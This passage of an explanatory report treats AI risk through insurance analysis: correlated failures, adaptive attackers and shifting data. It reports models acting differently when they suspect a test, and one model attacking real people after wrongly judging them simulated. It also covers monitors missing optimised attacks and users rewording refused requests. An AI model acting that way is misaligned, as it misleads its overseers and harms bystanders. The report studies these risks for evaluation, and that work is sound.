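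Some failures could also spread from one agent to another. Researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions that one agent passes to the next, though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found no major loss caused by such an attack. A copula or a fixed β would describe such failures poorly, because the number of agents affected depends on which agents communicate with each other.

Copies can also respond differently to the same trigger, because models usually sample their answers at random. If the same query reaches 1,000 copies, the share that fail will be close to the query's elicitation probability. About ten will fail if that probability is 0.01, and about 900 if it is 0.9. Worst-query risk is therefore also the share of copies that would fail if the worst query reached all of them at once, assuming they have the same instructions and tools.

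Testers can measure this probability on a single copy for any trigger they think of. Because the copies are identical, the result applies to the others more directly than an inspection of one car applies to the next. But the test can't show how often the trigger will occur, how many deployments it will reach, or whether those deployments all rely on the same backup. Both of the portfolios above have an average failure rate of 1%, so even a precise measurement of that rate can't distinguish them.

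### Do different models make the same errors?

A company might hope to avoid shared failures by using several different models. Software engineers tried something similar decades ago, when they had several teams write the same program and made the finished versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who worked without communicating. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

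Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had 23 models write the same missile-interception program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial test. In a million further cases, at least two of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The excess was far larger within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 such joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

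Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the coding agent often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups had none. But one program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. Outvoting that program therefore explains much of the gain. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, so voting made a group less likely to fail but did not much reduce the number of failures when it did.

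Different language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

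Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared weakness. Certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will all appear to make the same mistake. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which a company needs to know if it uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. An evaluation that relies on an AI grader can therefore miss failures that the grader shares with the model it grades.

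The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices had been independent. This shows how strongly the models agree, but not that they are wrong, since 20 perfect judges would all choose the same people and reject the other 75%.

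In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks. They corrected for tempting answers by using the errors of other models as the baseline. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. A simpler comparison of meaning didn't predict shared errors on its own. The link with compression was modest (a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for meaning and ability), so a developer could use it to help choose a second model but not to certify that the two are independent.

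The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. At the average correlation of 0.77, the pooling formula implies that averaging all three models reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared weaknesses, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, and a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions.

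These studies give good evidence that errors by models from different companies are not independent. They don't give a value of ρ for catastrophic failures, because nearly all the errors they counted were ordinary mistakes on tests.

### Concentration among providers

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes two ways for losses to spread. One is concentration, where many organisations depend on one provider. The other is correlation, where separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or decision logic. Correlated failures can be harder to notice because nothing goes offline, and the pattern may appear only later, as similar complaints or lawsuits at unrelated companies.

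For one study, researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, then sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study is evidence of what insurers worry about, and it is useful to separate poor understanding of a risk from the potential spread of losses because the two need different measurements.

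Concentration is easier to measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing infrastructure. If the three model providers have equal shares of that 80%, two randomly chosen deployments have at least a 21% chance of sharing a provider. Unequal shares would raise that chance. If failures have a correlation of 0.25 between deployments that share a provider and zero otherwise, the average correlation is about 0.05, the value in the example of 1,000 companies.

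Market share is only a rough guide to accumulation. A provider might serve 30% of all deployments but 70% of those that can move money. Market share also leaves out indirect dependence, as when a company buys from two software suppliers without knowing that both use the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. Counting providers would not reveal those shared vulnerabilities.

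### The CrowdStrike outage

A clear recent example of accumulation comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company later traced the crash to a bug that had been in its software for months. Earlier updates of the same type had never activated the bug, but the July update activated it on every machine that received it.

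Those computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. An analyst who measured exposure by the number of devices would have expected a much smaller loss. CyberCube's early estimate of the insured loss was $400 million to $1.5 billion. The monitoring company Parametrix put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies alone, excluding Microsoft. Insured losses were therefore only part of the harm, and even for such a visible event, the high end of the insured estimate was almost four times the low end.

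CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But technicians spent days repairing many of the others by hand.

### Why accumulation may still be low

AI has not yet caused a comparable loss, and there are reasons to think the present risk is moderate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to be triggered. Security researchers, rather than attackers, revealed most of the known vulnerabilities.

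Backups work best when a model stops responding, because software can detect that and switch automatically. They help much less when the model keeps responding but gives wrong answers. If thousands of companies switch at once, they could overload the backup provider. By the rule of three, three years without a major event rule out only rates above about one a year.

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the provider can repair every copy at once. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has one failure every ten years on average. If they run separate systems that each take 30 days to repair, they lose 3,000 days of service a year in total. If they share a model that always fails everywhere at the same time but takes one day to repair, they lose 1,000 days all at once every decade on average, or 100 days a year. Most of the companies would prefer the shared model, but an insurer that covers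 all of them, or a country whose hospitals are among them, might prefer separate systems.

A provider that hosts its own model can reverse a bad update for all its customers within minutes if the repair works, but copies of an open-weight model stay faulty until each owner replaces them. Even a fast repair can't recover money that an agent has already sent to a thief.

### Measuring joint failure

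Testers can measure joint failure by running different models on the same cases and counting how often they all fail. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues for this measure in settings like hiring and lending, where someone wrongly rejected by one model would want to try another. The measure also applies to safety monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 10,000 attacks. If their failures were independent, about one attack would be missed by both. If 40 are missed by both, the monitors share 40% of their misses (β is about 0.4), and the second adds much less protection than its own score suggests.

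For copies of one model, testers could vary the deployment instead of the model. They would send each possible trigger to many copies with different instructions and tools, and record the share P that fail. If p is the average of P over all triggers, the correlation between deployments is

ρ = Var(P) / [p(1 − p)]

If every trigger makes 1% of deployments fail, ρ is 0. If one trigger in 100 makes all of them fail and the others cause no failures, ρ is 1. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases. The highest values of P matter more than ρ, for the reason the two portfolios showed. The calculation must also weight each trigger by how often it would occur in practice, which has to come from incident records or expert judgement.

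Some of the missing information is about exposure and can be collected without testing the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends tracking what share of agents depend on the same models, clouds, tools and data sources, and says nobody does so systematically today. Zurich advises companies to test whether they can keep critical work going or switch to an alternative when an AI system fails. A regulator could ask many companies to run that test on the same day, which would show whether the backup providers can handle the extra demand.

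Developers can also record how quickly each update reaches their customers. If an update goes to 1% of deployments on the first day, and the developer would notice a serious fault within that day, a bad update can damage about ten of 1,000 companies. If it goes to everyone at once, it can damage all of them. Testing a single copy would not distinguish the two policies.

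## What changes when users, or the model itself, react to being measured?

Some of the triggers that make many copies of a model fail together are accidents, such as a faulty update, and others are found by people who look for them. An insurer can estimate hurricane losses from how often storms have struck each stretch of coast, because where a storm lands doesn't depend on how well the buildings there are protected. An attacker, however, may study a model's defences and choose the weakest place. The evaluator then needs to estimate something closer to the largest loss from any weakness the attacker can find than to an average over a fixed distribution.

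Suppose a group plans to attack one of two buildings, and a successful attack on either would do $200 million of damage. An attack would succeed 50% of the time at building A and 40% at building B, so the group chooses A, and the expected loss is $100 million. The owner of both buildings then spends the whole security budget on A, which halves the chance of success there. If security had no effect on the group's choice of target, just as it has no effect on a storm's path, the expected loss would fall to $50 million. But the group switches to B, where the expected loss is $80 million. Protecting A has raised the probability of an attack on B from 0 to 1, and it reduces the owner's expected loss by $20 million instead of $50 million.

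If the budget can cut the two success rates by a total of 25 percentage points, split in any way, the owner does best to cut A's by 17.5 and B's by 7.5. An attack on either then succeeds 32.5% of the time, and the expected loss is $65 million whichever one the group attacks. An owner who relied on records of past attacks, all of them on A, would see no reason to spend anything on B.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

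Before September 2001, most American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary property policies and charged nothing extra for it. The 11 September attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers soon began to exclude terrorism. Within about a year, the companies that modelled hurricanes had released terrorism models with a similar structure. Their event catalogues listed possible targets and weapons, and engineers could estimate the damage from a truck bomb much as they estimated wind damage.

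The event rates were much harder to estimate. The modelling company AIR got them from panels of former intelligence and counterterrorism officials. Its rival RMS used game theory, the study of how parties make choices when they respond to each other. In its model, attacks shifted towards softer targets when security improved at prominent ones. Insurers generally trusted the damage estimates more than the rates. Many limited their total exposure within a few hundred metres of likely targets. Like the prescribed scenarios described earlier, such limits don't require a probability.

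Governments took on much of the remaining risk. Britain had already set up a state-backed reinsurer, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombs in the City of London. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays part of the losses from a very large attack. Governments stepped in partly because the possible losses were so large and partly because the risk was hard to measure. The best information about attackers' plans is secret, and governments' own actions affect how often attacks happen, so private insurers had little basis for setting a rate.

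### When an attack probability misleads

The US Department of Homeland Security promoted a formula much like the ones in catastrophe models:

risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) objected that both probabilities depend on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's estimates. If attackers avoid the plans that the defender ranks as most likely, they make the ranking wrong. If they instead copy the top-ranked plan because they are unsure what will work, their choice makes the ranking correct.

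Estimates can mislead even if they stay secret. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out before choosing a plan.

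| What the attacker can check first | Chance of attack on A, on B | Expected deaths, all defence on B | Expected deaths, defence split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0%, 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40%, 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 30%, 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who relies on the original probabilities expects an attack on B and puts the whole defence there. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts, which here means splitting the defence. However, splitting doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't check anything.

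Brown and Cox call the last row the lowest risk, because 28% of the time the attacker learns that both plans would fail and calls off the attack. But every attack that happens succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker cannot check anything. Similarly, someone who can test an AI safeguard in private may leave fewer failed attempts in the developer's logs and still be more dangerous.

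Past records can also make the less effective type of attack look more dangerous. In another invented example, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, but elite attackers made most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers made nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A (91% against 50% for elite attackers, and 10% against 5% for ordinary ones). A defender who strengthens defences against A and pushes attackers towards B would therefore see a larger share of attacks succeed. Logs of attempts to misuse an AI model could mislead in the same way if experts and beginners favour different techniques.

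*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, which Parnell, Smith and Moxley published the year before Brown and Cox's article, proposed a model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the result and picks the most damaging option, and the defender responds. Such a model can predict that the attacker will switch targets, but someone still has to specify what the attacker wants and knows. That judgement often comes from the same experts whose probabilities were in doubt. Replying to defenders of the formula, Brown and Cox wrote that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

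### Ransomware and the insurers

Cyber insurers have seen attackers adapt within a few years. Ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and insurers raised their prices and began to require stronger logins and offline backups. Backups let a victim restore locked files without paying, so many criminal groups started to steal the files as well and threaten to publish them. An estimate of how much backups reduce losses, based on earlier claims, would then have been too high. Some groups also searched stolen documents for the victim's insurance policy and used its limit to set the ransom, so the limit that was supposed to cap the insurer's loss also began to influence its size.

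### Users who keep trying

Random sampling of attack attempts understates the risk from a persistent user of an AI model. Suppose a safeguard faces ten types of attack. One succeeds 10% of the time, another 8%, and the other eight 0.1% each. The developer then fixes the safeguard against the 10% type, so that it also succeeds 0.1% of the time. The table compares a tester who picks a type at random for each attempt with an attacker who has found the type that succeeds most often.

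| Chance of at least one success | Random type | Best type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, before the fix | 1.9% | 10% |
| 1 attempt, after the fix | 0.9% | 8% |
| 20 attempts, before the fix | 32% | 88% |
| 20 attempts, after the fix | 16% | 81% |

The random test suggests that the fix halved the risk, but it barely affects an attacker who makes 20 attempts.

A few persistent attackers can cause more failures than all ordinary users combined. If ordinary users send ten million queries and one in a million fails, there are ten failures. A hundred attackers who make 20 attempts each send only 0.02% as many queries, but about 81 of them succeed at least once.

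Anthropic's forecasts left out this kind of adaptation. Rewording alone can change a request's risk by orders of magnitude, so a user who rewrites refused requests could find much riskier versions. OpenAI's replays of past conversations also keep the user's messages fixed. Each user's last message was a response to the older model, so the replay can't show how that user would have reacted to a refusal from the new one. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were estimating rates over all traffic, which a few persistent attackers would barely change.

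*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when researchers optimised the attacks. A loss estimate based on the standard tests could therefore be too low by a factor of 46 or more.

To measure the risk from attackers, evaluators can report the highest success rate that skilled testers reach with a stated amount of time, money and access. This rate is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a better search might find something worse. The rule of three can't supply an upper limit, because it assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and a new method of attack changes that distribution. Random sampling is still the right way to measure the failure rate for ordinary users, so a loss estimate needs both rates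 and an estimate of how many serious attackers there will be.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can also change how customers behave, through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Brown and Cox argued that the US terrorism act gave owners of infrastructure less incentive to protect it, but they did not measure the effect. In AI, a company might give an agent wider permissions once the agent has passed an evaluation or an insurer has agreed to cover it. The test results would then describe a more restricted system than the one in use.

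Adverse selection means that the riskiest customers tend to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose half of all firms have expected losses of $1,000 a year and the other half $5,000, and an insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges the average, $3,000. If the lower-risk firms find this too expensive and leave, the average expected loss among the remaining customers is $5,000. The insurer's estimate was correct as an average across all firms but is too low for the ones it still covers. Published evaluations could be biased in a similar way if developers release only the results that make their models look safe.

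In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have made the wrong figure more precise. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

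### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also behave differently in a test, even if nobody designed it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. This affects how much an actuary can learn from a rate measured in tests, although a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

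Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and d the share of deployment runs in which it does. Let r₁ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and r₀ its rate when it doesn't. Then

test rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

deployment rate = d × r₁ + (1 − d) × r₀

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s) and 5% of deployment runs (d). If it fails once in 10,000 runs when it suspects a test and once in 100 when it doesn't, its failure rate is 0.05% in testing and 0.95% in deployment, about 19 times as high. If the two conditional failure rates are swapped, the failure rate in testing is about 16 times the rate in deployment.

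Suspicion also reduces the value of a clean result. If a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs provide direct evidence about r₀. The 95% upper bound on r₀ is then about 7%, instead of 0.3%. Even those 40 may include runs in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

The evidence on the direction of the bias is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, though none did so very accurately. Describing a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Of 140 effects of framing on one set of harmful requests, 21 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about seven expected by chance.

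OpenAI found a bias in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that a single rate of test awareness is misleading, because different beliefs about a test affect behaviour differently.

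A model can also do real damage because it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

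An actuary would need the size and direction of the effect for the particular model, and developers rarely publish these. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked test awareness to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how those choices changed.

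More realistic tests are a partial remedy. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5 models mentioned being in a test about as rarely as in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, makes the same comparison and cautions that a model's not mentioning a test doesn't show that it is unaware of being tested.

Evaluators can also compare test rates with deployment rates after release and use the ratio to correct later test results. If a common failure is three times as frequent in deployment as in tests, they could triple the next model's test rate to estimate its deployment rate. This works only for failures frequent enough to count in both settings. Applying the same factor to a rare, catastrophic failure assumes that awareness of being tested changes both failure rates equally, but a model might suppress the catastrophic failure more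 during tests.

### Contracts that resist gaming

The company that operates an AI agent can also distort the measurements. The system described in an earlier section charges for each consequential action before the agent takes it. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, asks how an operator might reduce those charges without reducing the risk, and proposes contract terms to prevent this.

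| What the operator might do | Term that removes the advantage |
|---|---|
| Split one action into several smaller ones | The charge depends only on the running total |
| Choose the agent's fallback action after seeing the charge | The contract fixes the fallback in advance |
| Spread actions over several accounts or companies | The insurer adds up everything under common control |
| Use a model whose malformed requests never reach the pricing step | The operator pays a fee for each malformed request |
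| Declare a reliable model and run a worse one | The operator pays a penalty if monitoring detects the mismatch |

In Chen's example, an agent issues $1,000 of refunds through ten accounts. If each account pays 50% of any amount above $100, ten refunds of $100 cost nothing. Under pooled settlement, the operator pays 50% of the full $1,000, or $500.

Invalid requests matter because a system that counts only completed harmful actions would rate a broken agent as perfectly safe. In one set of runs, about 36% of Kimi-K2.5's requests were invalid, while three other models had none. Chen calculates that if invalid requests are free, an operator could prefer an agent that always fails and loses $500 a step to a reliable one that loses about $5,780. A fee of about $5,280 per invalid request would remove the failing agent's advantage, but an operator facing either loss would do better not to run the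 agent at all. The result depends on a charge about five times the actual average loss from a harmful action, so it is partly a sign that the charge is too high.

The penalty for declaring the wrong model must satisfy

penalty ≥ gain from misreporting / probability of detection

If an operator saves $200 by falsely declaring a more reliable model and monitoring detects this 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $667 to remove the expected gain. If monitoring detects it only once in 1,000 times, the penalty must be at least $200,000. If monitoring never detects it, no finite penalty is enough.

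Chen proves that honest behaviour is at least as profitable as any of the five kinds of gaming, provided the contract includes all these terms. The proof assumes that monitoring has some chance of detecting each profitable misreport, that the insurer can see which accounts are under common control, and that the operator runs one model for the whole term. It leaves out malicious users and treats only the operator as strategic. Fines may lead an operator to declare its model honestly, but they don't show how that model behaves when it doesn't classify its input as a test.

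The insurer sets its charges from a sample of the agent's past actions, so an operator who could choose that sample could make the agent look safer than it is. Chen also leaves this problem open, but suggests that the contract should require a separate audit sample that the operator doesn't select. Evaluators face the same problem when a developer supplies the test cases, and they can address it the same way, by drawing their own sample from real use.

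## Can past data speak for models and uses that keep changing?

Even a fair sample of an agent's real work describes only the period in which the agent did that work. Since then, the developer may have released a new version, and customers may have found new uses. Statisticians call this nonstationarity, meaning that the process that produces losses changes over time. According to *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, it arises when the causes of extreme events change over a period comparable to the length of the record. A climate that shifts over 10,000 years hardly affects 70 years of river levels, but an AI product that changes every few months can make even one year of incident reports misleading.

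### What changes in an AI deployment

| Source of change | Example | Problem with the old records |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new model replaces the one behind a customer-service agent | Failure rates differ, and new kinds of failure can appear |
| Tools and permissions | The agent used to draft refunds and can now pay them | Old mistakes cost little because a person caught them |
| Users and tasks | Customers start to ask the agent about tax | The old mix of requests was different |
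| Safeguards | A filter now blocks account numbers | Some old losses could not happen today |

A change in users or tasks is the easiest to correct for, because the model still fails at the same rate on each kind of request. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of billing questions and 2% of tax questions. If tax questions grow from 5% of traffic to 30%, the overall failure rate rises from about 0.2% to 0.67%, and an evaluator can calculate this by reweighting the old results. The correction needs enough old requests of each kind, and it is much less reliable for the worst case, because a tiny shift in the mix can change it. A new version of the model changes the failure rates, so reweighting the old results doesn't help.

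### How actuaries bring old losses up to date

The simplest tool is a trend factor. In an example from Werner and Modlin, average premiums grow by 2% a year, and the new policies start 2.5 years after the old ones on average. The actuary multiplies the old figure by 1.02^2.5, or about 1.05. If the true growth is 3%, the factor should be 1.077, so the estimate is only about 2.5% too low. Actuaries project losses in the same way.

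The part of a loss above a fixed threshold can grow faster than costs in general. A $1.1 million claim exceeds a $1 million threshold by $100,000. If all costs rise by 5%, the claim becomes $1.155 million, and the excess grows by 55%, to $155,000.

Actuaries can also restate old claims under present conditions. If a state raised the benefit for injured workers from 60% of wages to 65%, old wage claims would cost 8.3% more at the new rate. The higher benefit may also encourage more workers to claim, or to return to work later. Werner and Modlin leave the size of that indirect effect largely to judgement.

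Restating old losses can work when a limit is lowered but fail when it is raised. In another of their examples, a home insurer lowers its limit for jewellery, watches and furs from $5,000 to $3,000. Capping six old claims at the new limit shows that they would have cost 27.3% less. If the insurer had raised the limit to $6,000, it could not have calculated the effect from the old claims, because the records stop at $5,000. A company that lowers an agent's refund limit can restate its old losses in the same way, but one that gives the agent more freedom has no record of what the agent would have done with it.

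When patterns are changing, actuaries may give more weight to recent years or drop the older ones. This makes an estimate more responsive to change but less stable, and estimating rare losses requires long records. Werner and Modlin suggest that a medium-sized home insurer might need ten years of data to estimate its large fire losses, and that even 30 years may not be enough for hurricanes.

These methods work best when change is slow and continues in the same direction. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 13* (2009), which sets out American practice on trends, says that actuaries extrapolate from past insurance data unless there are strong indications against doing so. It also says that turning points are hard to spot.

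### When a hundred-year flood changes its meaning

Extreme value models can allow for change by letting their parameters depend on time. The simplest version moves the location parameter of the yearly maxima along a straight line:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

*Assessment of Future Changes in Intensity-Duration-Frequency Curves for Southern Ontario* (2017) uses this form for the storms that engineers design for. The chance that the highest level in year t exceeds z is then

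1 − exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ(t))/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

In the earlier flood example, the yearly maxima have a location of 3 metres, a scale of 0.3 metres and a ξ of 0, so the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year is 4.38 metres. The table shows what happens to that level if the location rises by one centimetre a year.

| Exceeding 4.38 metres | No trend | Rising 1 cm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
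| Chance in 30 years' time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 37 |
| Chance in 50 years' time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
| Average wait, starting now | 100 years | 37 years |
| Average wait, starting in 30 years | 100 years | 21 years |
| Chance of at least one in the next 50 years | 39% | 73% |

If flood risk stays constant, "a one-in-100-year flood" means both a 1% chance each year and an average wait of 100 years. If the risk changes over time, the two meanings are no longer equivalent, and each depends on the starting year. *Uncertainties in estimating the effect of climate change on 100-year return value* (2022) keeps the first meaning and calculates a separate 100-year level for each year. The last row of the table may be more useful to someone who has to build a flood wall, because it covers the period the wall has to stand.

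A trend in the location parameter shifts the level for every return period by the same amount. Changes in the other parameters are harder to notice. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) explains that a moderate change in the shape parameter ξ has a negligible effect on events with return periods under ten years but a strong effect on much rarer ones. If the scale parameter grows faster than the location, small events can become less common while extreme ones become more common, as in an example from *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula*.

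Modellers can tie the parameters to a cause, such as a measure of the climate, instead of to the calendar. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025), a study of the western Gulf Coast, recommends choosing causes on physical grounds and, for projections, using only those that climate models can simulate credibly.

ξ usually stays fixed, as it does in *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026), which models waves off the French coast. That study notes that estimating a 100-year value takes at least 20 to 30 years of data, a period over which the climate itself may change. Studies of simulated climates can let ξ vary too, as *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (2025) does to compare the values for 2025 and 2125. With a few decades of real measurements,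 holding ξ constant is mostly a necessity, and any error will matter most for the rarest events.

### What went wrong with wildfire insurance

For 30 years, California required insurers to base the catastrophe part of their wildfire rates on historical losses, according to the California Department of Insurance's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024). A 20-year average reflects conditions about ten years ago, so it understates a growing danger. A single event can also move it too much. If an insurer that normally loses $100 million a year to fires loses $4 billion in one year, its 20-year average rises by $195 million, although the danger may be no greater than the year before.

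Insurers in California had both problems. The consulting firm Milliman estimated that home insurers' underwriting losses in 2017 and 2018, when there were several huge fires, were about twice their total underwriting profits from 1991 to 2016. Rates then rose sharply. The old rules also did not account for fire prevention, as the California Department of Insurance (2024) pointed out, so a town that had cleared its brush got no credit for it. An AI developer has the same problem when old incidents make a model with new safeguards look more dangerous than it is.

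California began to allow forward-looking catastrophe models in rate-setting in December 2024 and had approved three wildfire models by October 2025. Opponents argued that models could raise rates, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025). A correct model would raise rates if the historical average was too low, so higher rates alone don't show that a model is wrong. But customers can check an average of past losses more easily than a simulation, and the state hired a specialist to examine the models.

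Analysts can also easily blame a trend on the wrong cause. *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal* (Rosanes, 2026) attributes 80% to 90% of the long-term rise in American losses from severe thunderstorms to construction costs and litigation rather than weather. An insurer that adjusted only for weather would miss most of the increase. Similarly, a rise in reported AI incidents may come mainly from more people using AI.

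Insurers regard these changes as fast. The modelling company Verisk expects insured catastrophe losses to average $171 billion a year worldwide, up $19 billion, or 12.5%, from its estimate a year earlier (Howard, 2026, *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*).

### Nine doublings in three years

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, and concludes that actuarial models will always lag behind. At that rate, task length would double nine times over a three-year claims history, growing by a factor of about 500. If agents could handle five-minute tasks at the start of the record, they could handle 43-hour tasks by the end.

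Longer tasks usually involve more actions before anyone checks the result, although losses don't necessarily grow in proportion to task length. Suppose each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious error. A task of ten actions then goes wrong about 0.1% of the time, while a task of 5,000 actions goes wrong about 39% of the time. To keep the risk per task the same with 500 times as many actions, the error rate per action would have to fall by a factor of about 500.

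A trend factor is little help when growth is this fast. If task length doubles every four months, the factor for 2.5 years is about 180. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that its original data showed a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of about 20. These two plausible rates give answers that differ by a factor of nine, whereas the wrong growth rate in Werner and Modlin's example caused an error of 2.5%.

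Evaluators could use task length to drive a time-varying model, much as climate scientists use temperature. But METR's measurements are uncertain, because it has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's April 2026 estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as 17.4 hours for tasks the model completes half the time, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. For tasks it completes 80% of the time, the estimate is 3.1 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all, so an evaluator who has to approve a model before release may not have the figure in time. Nobody has yet shown how task length relates to losses.

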